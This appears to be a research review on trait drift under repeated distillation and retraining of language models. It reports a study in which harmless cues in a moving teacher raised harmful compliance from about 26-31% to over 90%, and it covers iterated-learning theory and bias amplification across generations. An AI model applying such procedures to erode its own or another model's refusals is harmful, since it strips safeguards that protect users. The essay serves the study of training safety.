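Abdel Sadek and colleagues used context distillation, with a short cue such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls" as the teacher's extra text. They trained on 20 harmful requests that the original models had all refused or answered safely. After each answer, the student took one training step and became the next teacher.

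The main test was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests, none of them used in training. With "Excellent" as the cue and answers written by the teacher (off-policy training), compliance rose from 26% to 94% in Phi-4 14B and from 31% to 97% in Qwen3 14B. With "I like Owls" as the cue, Phi-4's compliance rose to 89%. On-policy training raised compliance less, but it still reached 47% to 57% with "Excellent", and 73% for Qwen3 with "I like Owls".

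Three controls help to narrow down the cause:

- With the cue "Do not help with my request", harmful compliance fell or stayed about the same. Repeated distillation therefore doesn't erode refusals whatever the cue.
- Ordinary fine-tuning on the original teacher's 20 safe answers slightly reduced compliance, so the problem wasn't in those answers.
- Off-policy distillation from a frozen teacher, with "Excellent" as the cue, didn't raise compliance either.

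The last control is the most informative because it points to the moving teacher as the cause. But the frozen teacher also kept supplying the same 20 answers, while the moving one wrote new answers as it changed. Testing a frozen teacher that writes new answers on every pass would separate the two effects. Kim and colleagues' results on mathematical reasoning are also evidence against moving teachers.

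The effect didn't depend on a fixed phrase. In another experiment, a second model played a friendly user told to accept refusals and never press for an answer. In the on-policy version, this user praised the initial refusals, but Qwen3's compliance on SORRY-Bench still rose from 31% to as much as 55%. It rose to 64% in an off-policy version where the user stated a style preference beforehand. However, the on-policy user had to respond positively to everything, so once the model began to comply, the user praised that too.

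Larger models changed more. In the Qwen3 family, with "Excellent" as the cue, the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) became less compliant, while the largest model's (32 billion) compliance rose by 64 percentage points on SORRY-Bench and by 65 on StrongREJECT, another test of harmful compliance. Smaller models started out more compliant, so their compliance had less room to increase, which probably explains part of the trend. The team attributes the trend to larger models reacting more strongly to text in their prompts, which gives distillation a stronger signal.

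### How far the result reaches

These figures are closer to a worst case than to a typical outcome. For each setup, the team reported the checkpoint with the highest harmful compliance on validation questions, after excluding models that gave broken answers more than 5% of the time. This selection exaggerates the effect but can't have created it, because the same selection produced no rise with the control cue.

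The effect also depended on the training prompts. Distillation on randomly generated harmless prompts did not raise compliance, although some specially selected harmless prompts did. In mixed sets, a few harmful requests were often enough to raise it. With 5 harmful requests and 15 random harmless ones, off-policy training brought compliance to 72% in Qwen3 and 90% in Phi-4, but on-policy training lowered it in Qwen3. The study shows that a developer can't assume a dataset is safe to train on just because the model's first answers to it are safe, though it doesn't show that distilling a model on, say, mathematics problems would normally destroy its refusals.

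The models became compliant before they became incoherent. At the reported checkpoints, they did about as well as before on school mathematics and on following instructions. With longer training they broke down, for example by repeating the cue. A developer who watched only general ability would have seen nothing wrong while the models were compliant but still coherent.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the damage begins in the first few tokens of an answer. Whether a model refuses depends heavily on how its answer opens, and the measured differences between the original and the distilled Qwen3 were concentrated there. A cue might slightly change how likely each opening is, and the next teacher would then start from the changed model. Each change can be very small. Phi-4's compliance rate rose from 26% to 94% over four passes through the 20 requests, or 80 training steps, so the odds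 of compliance grew by about 5% per step on average.

This can't be the whole explanation, because adding either of the two harmless cues to the prompt left the original models' compliance unchanged or lowered it. If the cue's effect had stayed in the same direction at every step, the models should have kept their refusals or strengthened them. The direction must therefore have changed as the models changed, and nobody has yet shown how. One test would be to hold the distribution of opening tokens fixed during training and see whether compliance still rises.

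### Where the studies agree

The two studies' findings are compatible, although their titles suggest otherwise. Traits grew reliably when each round started from the previous round's weights and something renewed the push toward the trait. In Roe and colleagues' work, the push came from the preference for newer answers. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' work, it came from the cue in a teacher that was updated along with the student. A frozen teacher also pushes the student, but the push weakens as the student comes to match the teacher.

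| Study | Training | Weights carried over | Push renewed | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues | Copying, restarted | No | No | Rare |
| Roe and colleagues | Copying documents, continuous | Yes | No | None |
| Roe and colleagues | DPO, restarted | No | Yes | Mostly none |
| Roe and colleagues | DPO, continuous | Yes | Yes | Clear in three of four traits |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Frozen teacher with a cue | Yes | No | None |
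| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Moving teacher with a cue | Yes | Yes | Large |

The pattern has exceptions. Traits grew in a few restarted runs, and hopelessness grew about as readily with restarts as without them. No one has tested restarts in the cue experiment. Roe and colleagues' results suggest that compliance would rise much less if the student returned to its original weights each round while the latest model served as teacher. If compliance rose just as much, the changing teacher alone would be the cause.

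This matters because moving teachers are common, as in the method of Hübotter and colleagues. Continuing from the latest weights is the most convenient way for a model to accumulate skills, and it is also the setup in which traits grew most reliably.

### The theory of iterated learning

Cognitive scientists had already studied a similar process in people, called iterated learning. Each learner infers a rule from examples the previous learner produced, then produces examples for the next. In the Bayesian version, every learner starts with the same prior, a probability P(h) for each hypothesis h, and updates it after seeing the data d.

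What happens next depends on how learners choose a hypothesis. If they draw one at random according to its updated probability, the chain settles at the prior, as *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) explains. To see why the prior is stable, suppose a learner already holds each hypothesis with probability P(h). Its data then have their ordinary overall probabilities P(d), and the next learner holds h′ with probability

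Σ P(h′ | d) P(d) = P(h′)

where the sum runs over all possible data. So the next learner's probabilities are the prior again.

Suppose learners consider only two hypotheses, "be frank" and "flatter", and give frankness a prior probability of 80%. A frank learner flatters in a quarter of its replies and a flatterer in three quarters, and each learner sees a single reply from its predecessor. If the chain begins with a flatterer, the chance that the second learner is also a flatterer is 34%, falling to 22% for the third and 20% for the fourth. If it begins with a frank learner, the corresponding chances are 16%, 19% and 20%. Both chains approach the 20% prior probability of flattery.

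If learners instead always choose the most probable hypothesis, the chain goes to an extreme. One flattering reply raises the probability of "flatter" to only 43%, so every later learner chooses frankness. If the prior had favoured flattery by the same margin, every later learner would choose flattery. This case differs from the previous one much as sharpening differs from exact copying.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) analysed the second kind of chain in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. They proved that, under their assumptions, the chain ends at a single hypothesis where the prior has a peak. A filter between rounds restricts the outcome to hypotheses that pass it. In one experiment, a language model repeatedly invented acronyms after seeing its own earlier examples. When 4 of the 20 starting examples were common words, the share of common words rose to about 94%. When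 a filter passed on only uncommon ones, the share ended at 25%.

They also trained Llama-2-7B by repeated DPO, with another model judging which answer was more helpful. The answers kept getting longer because nothing in the procedure counteracted the preference for length. Telling the judge model to favour concise answers slowed this growth with little loss of helpfulness, though too strong an instruction made the answers less helpful. This kind of correction works well for length, which is easy to see, but someone has to notice a trait before they can correct it.

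The theory helps explain Roe and colleagues' restarted runs. They artificially added traits that the original models rarely showed, so fresh learners with the original model's prior should gradually lose them. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) notes that the speed of such changes depends on how much data passes between generations. The prior can take over when only a few dozen answers are passed on, but 1,000 answers can preserve an unlikely trait for a long time.

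Guo and colleagues also found that a property can rise before it falls. They retrained two models for ten generations, restarting from the same base model each time, and measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. The measure peaked at 0.47 in the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Whether a study finds growth or decline can therefore depend on which generations it compares.

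The theory is less useful when each student starts from its predecessor's weights, because it assumes that every learner has the same prior, and such a student inherits a different one. The chain then has no fixed level to return to. Neural networks also aren't ideal Bayesian learners, even when weights don't carry over.

### Demographic bias across generations

Ordinary models already have gender bias, so researchers can use it to test these ideas without implanting a trait. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on human-written biographies from 28 professions, then for five rounds on biographies it had written itself. The table shows how much the model's success at identifying a person's profession differed between men and women. This gap was 13.2 after training on the human-written biographies. In seeded generation,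 the model continues the first 30 tokens of a real biography, while in few-shot generation it sees three real examples and writes a new one.

| Generation and starting weights | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded, carried over | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Seeded, restarted | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Few-shot, carried over | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
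| Few-shot, restarted | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that training on synthetic text consistently amplifies bias, and more strongly when weights carry over from one round to the next. The seeded results support this. With restarts, most of the increase in the gap came in the first round, and the gap then fluctuated. When weights carried over, the gap was largest in the last two rounds. In the few-shot results, however, the gap grew with restarts and returned almost to its starting point when weights carried over.

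The few-shot model with carried-over weights may simply have broken down. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 42.1% to 24.6%, about what guessing would give. Even the seeded model with carried-over weights lost 10 points, and these losses weaken the paper's claim that bias grows before general ability collapses. The gap did widen before the losses became severe, but the results come from one very small model.

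Other work has found that bias moves towards a stable level. In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) had a two-billion-parameter model write new instructions based on its previous ones for three generations, without retraining. They measured how strongly the instructions leaned towards stereotypically male or female topics. A low starting bias rose from 0.080 to 0.109, while two higher ones fell from 0.180 to 0.134 and from 0.273 to 0.203, as the sampling version of iterated learning predicts. However, the run with the highest starting bias still ended well above the supposed equilibrium of 0.11 to 0.13, and a simpler count of stereotyped pronouns rose in two of the three cases and barely changed in the other.

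Political bias can follow a similar path under retraining. Kovač and colleagues varied the mix of left-wing and right-wing senators' tweets in their training data and used a fresh base model in each generation. Strong leanings in either direction became weaker, a moderate left-wing leaning became stronger, and a moderate right-wing one reversed. All three changes could occur if retraining shifts bias towards the same mildly left-wing level.

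A bias can stabilize at an unacceptable level. If a model returns to the same level of bias wherever it starts, cleaning up the first dataset helps only temporarily, and the developer has to change the level the model returns to. Kattamuri and colleagues tried this by pairing every gendered instruction with a gender-swapped version, and report that bias in a simple downstream classifier fell by 91% on average. The evidence for this remedy is weak, though, because without the pairing, the data that started out most biased had the lowest bias score on the same measure.
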